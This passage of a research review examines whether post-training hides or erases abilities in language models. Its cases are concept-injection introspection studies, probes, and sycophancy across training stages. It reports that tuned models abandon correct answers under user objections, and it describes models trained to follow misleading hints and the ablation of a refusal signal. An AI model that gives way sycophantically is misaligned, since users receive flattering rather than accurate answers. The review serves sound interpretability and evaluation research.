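The evidence has to come from the tuned model itself. It favours suppression if the effect can be read from the model's internal states but is missing from its answers, or if a small, specific change brings the effect back. A change is specific if it targets the suspected cause, such as a tendency to refuse, and carries no information about the effect. For example, removing a model's tendency to refuse does not teach it to conform, so if it then starts conforming to a group, that favours suppression.

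Researchers have applied both tests to an unusual ability, that of noticing when someone has tampered with a model's internal states.

### Injecting a concept

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector v that represents the concept. He then injected the concept by adding this vector to the activations h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α:

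h_new = h + αv

The researchers tell the model that they will inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. The text is the same on every trial, so a model that answers correctly from its first words must be using something in its internal state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

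As with other yes-or-no questions, scoring needs two rates:

hit rate = P(model reports an injection, given an injection)

false-alarm rate = P(model reports an injection, given none)

The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is the effect. Claude Opus 4.1 had no false alarms in 100 trials.

### An ability that post-training both creates and hides

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. They tested the base model, the tuned model, and a copy of the tuned model from which they had removed the internal signal that drives refusals.

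| Model | Injection strength | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | −2.8 to −0.6 |
| Tuned | 2 | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 |
| Tuned, refusal removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% | 56.5 |
| Tuned | 4 | 38.2% | 0% | 38.2 |

The base model answered yes about as often without an injection as with one. The tuned model answered yes more often when there was an injection, but it still missed most injections at strength 2. Removing the refusal signal raised its hit rate almost sixfold. Macar and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit also blocks accurate reports.

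They made this comparison at strength 2 because the altered model becomes incoherent at higher strengths. At that strength, the removal increased the difference between hits and false alarms by 46 points. The gain is only 18 points when compared with the tuned model's result at strength 4, so much of the removal's effect was to let the model report weaker injections.

The removal may have made the model readier to say yes without making it any better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. In the altered model, an injection raises the log-odds of a yes by 3.1. The tuned model would show about the same increase if its true false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of zero, and ruling out a rate that low takes at least 600 independent control trials without a false alarm. Greater readiness to say yes would still be evidence of suppression, because it produces more hits than false alarms only if the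 model already registers the injection.

The prompt format is unlikely to explain the difference between the tuned model and the base model, which received a conversation labelled "User:" and "Assistant:". Without its chat template, the tuned model detected fewer injections, but it still detected some and had no false alarms.

To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested the checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B. The base model had many false alarms and did not discriminate. After SFT, it said yes 11.5 points *less* often with an injection than without one. After DPO, false alarms were close to zero and the difference was +9.8 points. They then trained the SFT checkpoint themselves, using the same 5,000 preference pairs in different ways:

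| Training added to the SFT checkpoint | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" swapped | −21.8 |
| SFT on the better responses only | −13.5 |

The model had to learn to prefer good responses to worse ones, because seeing good responses alone was not enough. The subject of the responses mattered much less, and the difference stayed above 8 points whichever subject area the researchers left out, including safety. However, DPO doesn't account for everything. When the researchers applied it to the Gemma base model, the best result was +4.6 points, far below the 38.2 of Google's own tuned version.

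In Gemma, post-training seems to have created an ability and also suppressed much of its expression. Simply comparing the base and tuned models at strength 2 would show a modest ability appearing after post-training, but not the larger one that was hidden. If the suppression had been slightly stronger, neither model would have had any hits, and the ability would have looked absent. Testing the tuned model for suppression is therefore still necessary when the base model shows no effect.

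The base model's null result is also questionable, since a model that says yes 42% of the time whether or not there is an injection may not be doing the task. Macar and colleagues looked for a difference inside the models. In the tuned model, some components in the later layers promote the answer "no" by default, and injections make them less active. Holding the most important ones at their normal level during an injection cut the hit rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The strongest of these components responded much less to injections in the base model. This supports the view that the mechanism developed in post-training, but the researchers chose the components from the tuned model and could have missed a different mechanism in the base model.

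Base models can succeed at a related task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a change into a model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The Olmo 3 32B base model was right in 89.6% of trials when the injection was at the first layer, but in only 37.7% when it was six layers later. Guessing would give 11.1%. So a base model can report where an injection occurred, at least under favourable settings, even if it cannot reliably say whether there was one.

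### Following the signal through the layers

Some tuned models appear to lack the ability. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone counting sampled answers would have recorded a null result.

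They then used a *logit lens*, which converts an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The model has 64 layers, and the injection covered layers 21 to 42. A difference between trials with and without an injection appeared at around layer 48 and was largest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The difference shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

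Changing the prompt brought some of this into the answers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. Documents of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less with the same question. The model also did better on a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", but it could answer that one by reporting whichever concept was active, without detecting that anyone had injected it.

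Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the late drop but did not test them. The first is that post-training penalised claims to unusual abilities, and only this one would be suppression by post-training. The second is that pretraining text rarely describes an AI that can report on its own states. The third is that the question is so unlike anything in training that the model defaults to answering "no".

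The most direct test would be to repeat the experiment on the Qwen base model. If the signal reached the base model's answers but faded in the tuned model, post-training would be the likely cause. If it faded in both models, the likely cause would be pretraining. An internal readout can show that a signal is lost before the answer, but finding out why still requires the matched base model. The Gemma results favour post-training as the cause, but they come from a different model, and nobody has checked whether the same kind of component causes the drop in Qwen.

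Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found the late drop in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and they cite similar evidence from two larger models in Lederman and Mahowald (2026), *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models often detect only that something is wrong. When their models named the wrong concept, it tended to be a common, concrete one such as "apple". The suppressed signal may therefore be much vaguer than a thought about bread.

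### Signals that the model does not use

Researchers often read internal states with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. A probe can succeed where the model's answers fail, but that gap alone does not show that post-training suppressed the answers. Rubin and colleagues found the same gap in a model that had not yet been post-trained. After only 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe identified the altered sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were at chance. With random weights, before any training, the probe was right in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

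A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no tendency to suppress. A probe can still succeed on it, because the altered activations leave a trace that spreads to later tokens and the probe learns to recognise that trace. The researcher should therefore train the same probe on the tuned model, the base model and a randomly initialised network. If the probe works equally well on all three, its success is little evidence of what post-training did.

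For the conformity experiment, the researcher could train a probe to detect which line the model favours, using questions without a group, then apply it to the tuned model's activations when a group is present. If the probe's score for the group's answer rises in the middle layers and falls before the output, that looks like suppression. However, the model has to represent the group's answer just to understand the transcript, and this alone could raise the score. A control transcript should therefore contain the same wrong answer without anyone endorsing it, for example as the number of the room where the test took place. Only a larger rise with the group than in the control suggests that the model leans towards the majority.

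Even then, the model may not use the signal the probe detects. To test this, the researcher has to change the signal and see whether the answer changes too, as Macar and colleagues did with the components that promote "no".

### Did the change reveal the effect or create it?

An intervention that makes an effect appear may have created it rather than revealed it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect injections only because the injections made it more likely to say yes to any question. The same model could still identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, with up to 88% accuracy compared with 10% for guessing. A bias towards "yes" can't produce that result, so a task with several possible answers is safer than a yes-or-no question.

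If yes-or-no questions are unavoidable, unrelated ones can show whether injections make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. Lindsey used questions that Claude Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no", and injections did not make it say "yes" more often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 points on factual questions with obvious answers. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points, and in several conditions it was larger than on the questions about injections. Easy questions are therefore a weak control, because the probability of an answer hardly changes when the model is sure of it. The control questions should start at about the same log-odds as the main one.

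Macar and colleagues also have evidence that injection does not simply push Gemma toward answering "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between the two vectors, then the same difference with its sign reversed. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", at most one of the two injections should trigger it, but both did in 23.3% of pairs.

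These controls apply only to the injection. Removing the refusal signal is a second intervention and needs its own control, since any damage of that size might change a model's answers. Macar and colleagues removed a random signal of equal size in each of five models, and in most settings this did not improve discrimination over the unaltered model. Removing the refusal signal improved it in all five at the best setting, by between 14.6 and 58.2 points. Averaged over injection layers at strength 2, the gain ranged from almost nothing in Olmo 3.1 to 32.9 points in Gemma. The size of the suppression therefore varies by model, and the headline result comes from the model where it was largest.

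They also got similar results by training the tuned models on about 1,000 preference pairs in which the better response affirmed having something like internal states and the worse one denied it. This raised hits in all five models at strength 2 and left false alarms near zero. Pairs that rewarded only an emotional tone produced many more false alarms. The agreement is reassuring because two such different interventions are unlikely to share the same side effects.

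An intervention gives weaker evidence of suppression if it was trained to produce the effect. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to make Gemma answer correctly, using 8,000 examples with and without injections. Detection of new concepts rose by 74.7 points with no false alarms. They conclude that the vector mainly amplified an existing ability, which is plausible given how little a single vector can store. But the training examples showed the model what to do, whereas removing the refusal signal gave it no examples.

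The altered model also has to remain able to do the task. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how a behaviour can seem to vanish because the model has stopped working. They trained Qwen3 4B to follow misleading hints on multiple-choice questions, then tried several ways of removing the habit. After one of these, hints turned right answers into the suggested wrong ones 0.6% of the time, down from 71.9%. But the model's accuracy was only 0.7% on questions with a hint, compared with 39.5% on questions without one, so a check that used ordinary questions would have missed most of the damage. A check of general ability should include prompts in the same form as the experiment.

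### Bringing a behaviour back with further training

A behaviour that was only suppressed may return when training continues. He and colleagues tested this on models whose history they knew, because they had trained the behaviour in and then out again. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the first round of training raised the hint-following rate from 26.1% to 70.3%, and SFT on correct answers then lowered it to 5.9%. They then continued training with either the data that had taught the habit or ordinary reasoning examples.

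If a model starts following hints again after further training on the original data, it may have relearned the habit after losing it completely. The researcher should therefore check whether it relearns the habit faster than a copy that never had it. Ordinary reasoning examples don't teach hint-following, so if the habit returns after training on those, that is better evidence that it had survived.

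This comparison is harder for a tendency from pretraining, because there is no copy of the model without it. One solution is to train the tuned model on an invented habit of similar difficulty that the base model doesn't show, such as copying the second speaker. If the tuned model learns to follow a unanimous group from far fewer examples than it needs to learn the invented habit, some of the old tendency probably remains.

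He and colleagues conclude that SFT often suppresses a behaviour only shallowly. Their method uses reinforcement learning and starts some practice answers partway through a bad response, so the model learns to recover. In most of their settings this made the behaviour less likely to return, though for hint-following in Qwen3 4B, SFT held up better against a large amount of the original data.

Better suppression methods will make it harder to tell whether a behaviour that fails to return is really gone. Erasure becomes more credible if several different tests fail to recover the behaviour, provided the same tests can recover one known to have survived. A model like the ones He and colleagues built could serve as that positive control.

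### Models without a public base version

Most commercial models have no public base version, and outsiders usually can't see or change their internal states. Their developers have access to both. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, compared released Claude models with unreleased variants that had the same base model but were post-trained to avoid refusals. Some older released models were reluctant to take part in the experiment, and their variants did better. In the Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 variants, hits clearly exceeded false alarms. Other variants had many false alarms, but no released model did. Anthropic's base models also had many, and none of them distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one.

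This agrees with the Gemma results, where removing refusal also raised hits. The evidence is less specific, however, because the variants had different post-training, which also put less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness. Any of these differences could have changed how readily the models reported an injection.

Outsiders can use an open matched pair as a stand-in for a closed model. This can show that ordinary post-training can suppress an effect, but not that it did so in the closed model. The risk of choosing an unrepresentative pair is considerable. The document that raised accuracy from 50% to 70% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered it from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly because false alarms rose to 97%. Someone using either model to predict a closed one could have got the direction wrong. Testing several pairs from different developers would at least show how much the result varies.

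Researchers can still test the closed model indirectly. They can reword the question, ask how other people would answer, or, where the service allows it, read probabilities or write the start of the model's reply. Some developers also let customers fine-tune their models, which makes the relearning test possible. Each change needs control trials, as it would in an open model.

If an effect appears after a neutral change, the closed model can produce it, but without the base model the researcher cannot tell whether post-training caused the original null result. If no effect appears, the tendency may be absent, erased or too well hidden for the tests to detect, so the researcher can claim only a null result for this model under the prompts tested.

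## Sycophancy, where base-model studies disagreed

Sycophancy is giving up a correct answer because the user suggests another. It is a well-known failing of chatbots. Researchers have tested many base models for it, but they still disagree about whether base models do it and which stage of training causes it.

### Conflicting results from 2022 to 2026

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to Perez and colleagues' 2022 study of opinions. The prompts in that study described a user's views and asked the model whether it agreed with a related claim. Large pretrained models already tended to side with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, where it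 grew with model size and increased with instruction tuning.

The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the 2022 study on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that chat assistants often dropped a correct answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In data on human preferences, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Sharma and colleagues therefore attributed sycophancy to preference training, but had measured only tuned models.

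The studies from 2026 disagree just as much. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, a separate study from *Many Biases, One Circuit*. The cues included the user's own guess and worked examples with wrong answers. The researchers counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one the cue suggested. In four of five model families, the base model switched only 0.2 to 4% as many times as the tuned model, so they concluded that tuning largely creates the susceptibility.

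Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged models' correct answers but did not test any base models. Olmo 3 7B abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that Gemma 3 4B dropped 40.7% of its correct answers after an objection, and Llama 3.2 3B 51.7%. Yao and colleagues cite these as base-model results, which is doubtful because "Base" in the original paper's tables means a model before the researchers altered its activations. A sample reply also opens by telling the user they are "absolutely correct to question me", which is how a tuned assistant writes.

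### Lead, push and flip

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the confusion comes from counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the suggestion influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measure these separately, in log-odds:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer), without the suggestion

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

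A *flip* occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's most likely one. This can happen only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Here is the same push applied to two models that prefer A on a question with two options:

| | Loosely held answer | Firmly held answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) before | 75% | 99% |
| Lead | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Push towards B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lead after | −0.9 | 2.6 |
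| P(B) after | 71% | 7% |
| Flip | Yes | No |

Counting flips would miss the effect on the firmly held answer, even though the suggestion moved both models equally in log-odds.

Yao and colleagues took the questions each model answered correctly without help, ranked them by the model's lead, and split them into five equal groups. This let them compare a base model and a tuned model on questions where the two had similar leads, and so were about equally firm.

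The study covered 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tulu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so there were four base models. Each checkpoint answered questions from four multiple-choice datasets, in plain format and in a chat template. A sentence before the question suggested one of the options. This sentence had 40 versions, which differed in who made the suggestion, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. In both formats, the prompt ended with "Answer:", and Yao and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. When they let the models keep writing, the written letter nearly always matched the most probable one, although the Mistral base model sometimes wrote no letter.

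### Suggestions placed before the question

Tuning increased the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. The models became more certain, but their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Within a model, the push from "I think the answer is B" varied by no more than a factor of two or three between the five groups, while the lead varied much more. Models therefore often flipped when their lead was small and rarely when it was large, and tuned models generally flipped less often than their base models.

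Every base model's answers shifted towards the suggested answer, and the sources of suggestions ranked in much the same order of influence as they did for the tuned versions. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between sources, such as whether a professor's statement shifted the model's answers more than a statement from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Across five lineages and four datasets, the same source had more influence on the base model and its released tuned version in 196 of 200 cases. These cases are not independent, but this agreement is good evidence that the ranking comes from pretraining.

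It is less clear that base models *defer* to anyone. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses no answer, but in every model it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, a professor's statement or the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. The unreliable stranger's suggestion had about the same effect as a bare mention. Much of what looks like sycophancy in base models may therefore be a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared.

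Tuning increased the extra push from a professor or the user to between two and four units in three lineages, but changed it little in the Llama 3.1 lineage. Part of the increase could be a matter of scale, because tuning that multiplies all log-odds by the same factor enlarges both the push and the lead and leaves the model no closer to flipping. Comparing models at equal leads does not fix this, because a lead that is typical for the tuned model may be unusually large for the base model.

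The chat template made little difference to the base models' leads, except in Llama 3.1, and changed the push by at most 1.3 units. Yao and colleagues conclude that the template neither creates nor removes the effect. But 1.3 units is more than the professor's advantage over a bare mention in a base model, so the template can still change finer details.

In plain format, the OLMo 2 base model moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the professor's. When Yao and colleagues added the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", the professor's opinion had more influence than the user's. With or without the labels, the professor's opinion had more influence than an anonymous suggestion. The source a base model follows most may therefore depend on whether the prompt casts it as an assistant, although the researchers tried these labels on only one base model.

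### Objections after the model has answered

In the second part of the study, the user replied to the model's answer, either objecting without naming an alternative or suggesting a specific wrong option.

| User's reply | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" | Dropped at most 20% of answers in almost every group, and almost none of the firmest | After full post-training, dropped over half of the loosest answers and 6 to 52% of the firmest |
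| "I think the answer is B" | Mistral kept its firmest answers, while Llama 3.1 flipped on about half at every level of firmness | Flipped on 61 to 100% of answers overall |

After the bare objection, every tuned checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base model did at the same level of confidence. A general rescaling of log-odds can't easily explain this difference. Except for Qwen 2.5, the base models rarely changed even their least confident answers.

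The sentence naming an alternative had a much larger effect on the tuned models when it came as a reply than when it came before the question, where it had flipped 12 to 52% of answers. In most recipes, firm answers were no longer much less likely to flip. OLMo 2 flipped on all of its firmest answers after SFT, and still did after DPO and reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would be harder to move when it was more certain. Qwen 2.5 was an exception. Its tuned version flipped on only about a quarter of its firmest answers and resisted better than its base model.

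The finding that base models withstand objections rests on three models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. All models received this test only in a chat template, and a base model that didn't understand the conversation might repeat its previous letter, which would look like standing firm. This is unlikely for Llama 3.1, whose base model often changed its answer when the user named a different one. It is harder to rule out for Mistral, whose base model kept its firmest answers whatever the user said.

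The base models also yielded more often on the dataset taken from Sharma and colleagues, where each question has only two options. Objecting to one option implies the other, so the objection may have worked like a specific suggestion.

### Which disagreements this explains

The difference between agreeing with a view stated in the prompt and backing down when challenged explains one disagreement well. Perez and Wei tested for agreement and found it in base models. Sharma's best-known test was whether assistants back down, which they mostly do after tuning, so both results can be true. However, applying this explanation to Perez and colleagues' 2022 study takes some extrapolation, because they asked about opinions that have no correct answer, whereas Yao and colleagues tested factual questions.

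Both nostalgebraist and Perez and colleagues tested whether base models agree with stated opinions, so a difference in what they tested does not explain why their results differed. Scoring the answers differently and changing the end of the prompt made little difference to nostalgebraist's results. The companies' pretraining data may be responsible, but outsiders cannot inspect it. Model size doesn't clearly explain the difference either. Yao and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at up to 72 billion, and the base models' sycophancy did not clearly increase with size.

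Yao and colleagues suggest that their measure also reconciles their results with those of Gupta and colleagues, because flip rates can be a misleading measure of how much a suggestion influences a model. But the two studies contradict each other on the flip rate itself. When the suggestion came before the question, Yao and colleagues found that tuned models generally flipped less often than base models, while Gupta and colleagues found that they usually flipped far more often.

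More likely, most of Gupta's base models were not doing the task. They received the same prompts as the tuned models, and Gupta and colleagues describe no answer cue like Yao's "Answer:". The study counted a case only if the model answered the plain question correctly and then, when the prompt suggested another answer, gave either the correct answer or the suggested one. Llama 3.1 had 12,686 such cases after tuning and 3,173 as a base model, while Mistral had 11,290 after tuning and 1,437 as a base model. Yet in Yao's study, the base and tuned versions of each model were almost equally accurate on MMLU. Gupta's base models must therefore have answered far fewer plain questions correctly or often switched to an option that was neither correct nor suggested.

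A low flip rate among the remaining cases is weak evidence of resistance. A base model that always answered "A" would be right whenever A was correct, and it would never flip. When the cue was the user's own guess, the Llama base model flipped in none of its 159 usable MMLU cases, compared with 258 of 971 for the tuned model. The published counts do not show whether a fixed preference for certain letters contributed to this.

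Qwen 2.5 had by far the most usable cases of any base model. As Yao's account predicts, it flipped more often before tuning (54% of usable cases) than after (24%). Gupta and colleagues suggest another possible reason for this exception: tuned models helped write and filter Qwen's pretraining data, though their study's design cannot test this explanation.

Their internal evidence is also closer to Yao's position than their conclusion suggests. They trained a probe on base-model activations to predict on which questions the *tuned* model would change its answer. When the cue was the user's guess, the probe scored 0.70 with the guess in the prompt and 0.54 without it (chance is 0.5). The average difference for five other cues was only 0.03. Base models thus seem to represent a user's suggestion more clearly than the other cues, even when it does not change their answers. This fits the finding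 in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that a little generic tuning was enough to make the Llama base model follow hints.

### Whether SFT or DPO is responsible

The studies also differ on which training stages increase sycophancy. In Gupta's experiment, OLMo 2's flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, whereas in Blank's experiment, the main increase for Olmo 3 came with DPO. Yao and colleagues found that Tulu 3 gave way to objections most after SFT and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 became more sycophantic at every stage.

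Blank and colleagues provide good evidence that the data explains much of this. Half of Olmo 3's preference pairs paired a better response from Qwen3 32B with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model is 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give up a correct answer when challenged. DPO on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate from 12% to 35%. When the researchers swapped the better and worse responses, DPO lowered it to 0.6%.

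Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples in the full preference dataset of a user correcting the model, and in those the model did not wrongly back down. DPO seems to have taught the student model many small differences between the two Qwen models, including the difference in how readily they give way. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

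The official Tulu 3 models became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in Tulu's preference data with responses from the same two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled. DPO can therefore raise or lower sycophancy depending on which models wrote the responses. These results do not explain the increases that Yao and Gupta found at SFT, because all of Blank's experiments started from a model that had already been through SFT.

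### What tuning changes inside the model

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* looked for the source of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B. On a prompt containing a wrong suggestion, it replaced one attention head's output with that head's output from the same prompt without the suggestion. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, the head had helped carry the suggestion. To find heads that retrieve answers in general, the study used prompts that swapped the letters of two options and contained no suggestion.

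The heads in the later layers that retrieve answers had almost identical effects in the base and tuned models. A line fitted to the tuned model's effects against the base model's had a slope of 1.01, where 1 means no overall change. For the early heads, which carry the suggestion, the slope was 1.33, and seven of the ten strongest were the same in both models. So tuning strengthened the heads that carry suggestions but barely changed the ones that retrieve answers.

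This fits Yao's finding that base models already respond to suggestions. It is compatible with the finding that tuning hardly changed the push in the Llama lineage, because the head measure is the *share* of a shift that each head accounts for, and a head's share can grow even if the shift does not. The comparison also used the impersonal sentence "The answer is (B)", because a base model may not treat "I" as the user.

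The mechanisms suggest a slightly different dividing line from Yao's. Whether the user names an alternative may matter more than whether the exchange is a conversation. When the user named a wrong answer in a second turn, eight of the tuned model's ten most important early heads were the same as for a suggestion before the question. For a bare objection, only four were the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. This dividing line would also explain why the Llama base model often gave way to a named alternative but rarely to a bare objection. Nobody has yet looked for the heads that respond to bare objections in a base model.

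### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Tuned models do not all give way to objections. In the same study of attention heads, the tuned Gemma 2 9B changed only 0.8% of its answers after a bare objection, compared with 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The test used only questions that each model still answered correctly after the options were rearranged, which probably selected for stable answers. Yao and colleagues did not test Gemma, so their result for "every" tuned checkpoint may not extend to it.

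Yao's measure relies on a single letter. In a longer reply, a model might defend its answer, say it is unsure, or agree politely and then repeat the correct answer. Reasoning before the answer could also change the result. In a small pilot, Gupta and colleagues found that the internal signal of cue-following was much weaker when models reasoned first, and largely unrelated to the signal in immediate answers.

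Tests that include only questions the model first got right also miss the cases where an objection helps. When Genadi and colleagues let Gemma 3 4B answer freely and then challenged it, 21% of its answers went from right to wrong, but 11% went from wrong to right. Training a model to ignore all objections would prevent both kinds of change. Firmness has the same drawback, because a large lead protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions.

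## What comparisons of base and tuned models have found

The sycophancy studies disagree partly because they measured different things, and the same is true of comparisons of other effects. Together, the comparisons still give a researcher some idea of what to expect before running an experiment. If post-training often removes effects that base models have, a null result in a tuned model is quite likely to be due to erasure or suppression. If post-training mostly leaves effects alone or creates new ones, absence is the better first guess.

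### Predicting 26 million human responses

The largest comparison uses Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants that Binz and colleagues compiled from hundreds of psychology experiments. Each participant's session is a plain-text transcript of the instructions, items and responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a compound was an English word, such as "bloodshed", and another if it wasn't, such as "bunkpunk".

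The model assigns a probability p to each of the person's responses, given the transcript up to that point. Its score is the average of −log p, called the *negative log-likelihood*, so lower is better. The Qwen 2.5 72B base model scored best, at 1.557. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every response a probability of about 21% would get the same score.

For each experiment, Binz and colleagues expressed the gap between base and tuned scores as Cohen's d, which divides the difference in means by the standard deviation. Averaged over experiments, ordinary instruction-tuned models were worse than base models by 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14 and models that also process images by 0.07. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random base model score is better than a random tuned model score about 53% of the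 time.

However, much of the spread in these scores comes from the participants, since some responses are hard for any model to predict. A large spread makes d small even if tuning shifts the model's probabilities consistently. The shift was consistent, appearing in almost every pair and every type of experiment.

In the main analysis, every model received the transcript without a chat template, so the prompt format does not explain the gap. Adding the template made the tuned models' predictions even worse, especially for Qwen 3.

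Overconfidence is a more serious alternative explanation. Suppose 70% of people choose A. A base model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61, and a tuned model that gives it 95% scores 0.93 (lower is better). Both models correctly favour A, but the tuned model is overconfident. If overconfidence explained the whole gap, tuned models would be just as good as base models at naming the most common response. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of choices, and the tuned models were less accurate. So post-training also changed which response the models rated most likely. The test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from overconfidence. Rescaling each model's log-odds to fit people as well as possible before comparing them would help to separate overconfidence from changes in the predicted response.

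The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that newer post-training moves models further from human behaviour. But the base models also got better at predicting people, so the gap could have widened even if the tuned models' performance had not changed.

Post-training does not always make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller collection of the same kind of transcripts, predicted people better on experiments outside its training data (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). Telling a model the participant's age, education or diagnosis changed d by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

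### A worse prediction is not a lost effect

Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts responses, and a model can get worse at this without losing any particular effect. In an invented framing experiment, 70% of people choose the sure option when the text describes gains and 30% when it describes losses, so the effect is 40 points. Here is how three models would score:

| Model | P(sure), gains | P(sure), losses | Effect | Negative log-likelihood |
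|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 0.61 |
| B | 95% | 55% | 40 points | 0.84 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.69 |

Model B shows the full human framing effect but chooses the sure option too often overall. Model C shows no framing effect, yet it predicts people's choices better than B does. If A were a base model and B its tuned version, B would score as less human-like than A on Psych-201, but a matched comparison of the framing effect would give a D of zero.

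The dataset is therefore good evidence that post-training changes how models respond in psychology experiments, but weak evidence about whether any particular effect survives it. The same applies to the finding that base models predict people better in repeated games. Since the transcripts are public, researchers could select the experiments with a treatment and a control and compute the effect in each model.

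### Reading times

Earlier studies compared language models' predictions with the time people spend reading each word. People slow down at words they don't expect, so a word's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it, helps predict its reading time. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) measured how much surprisal improved predictions already based on word length and frequency. They also tested two measures of how uncertain the model was before each word.

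The seven tuned models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families. Two sets of reading data and up to three measures per model gave 34 comparisons with a base model. The tuned model did worse in 19 and better in 15. The GPT-3.5 models always did worse, while the Falcon models did better in nine of 12 comparisons.

Kuribayashi and colleagues found a clearer pattern once they accounted for how well each model predicts text. Among base models, those that are worse at predicting text are better at predicting human reading times. Tuning made most models worse at predicting ordinary text, so by this trend it should have improved their predictions of reading times. But in 32 of 34 cases, the tuned models predicted reading times less well than the trend for base models would suggest.

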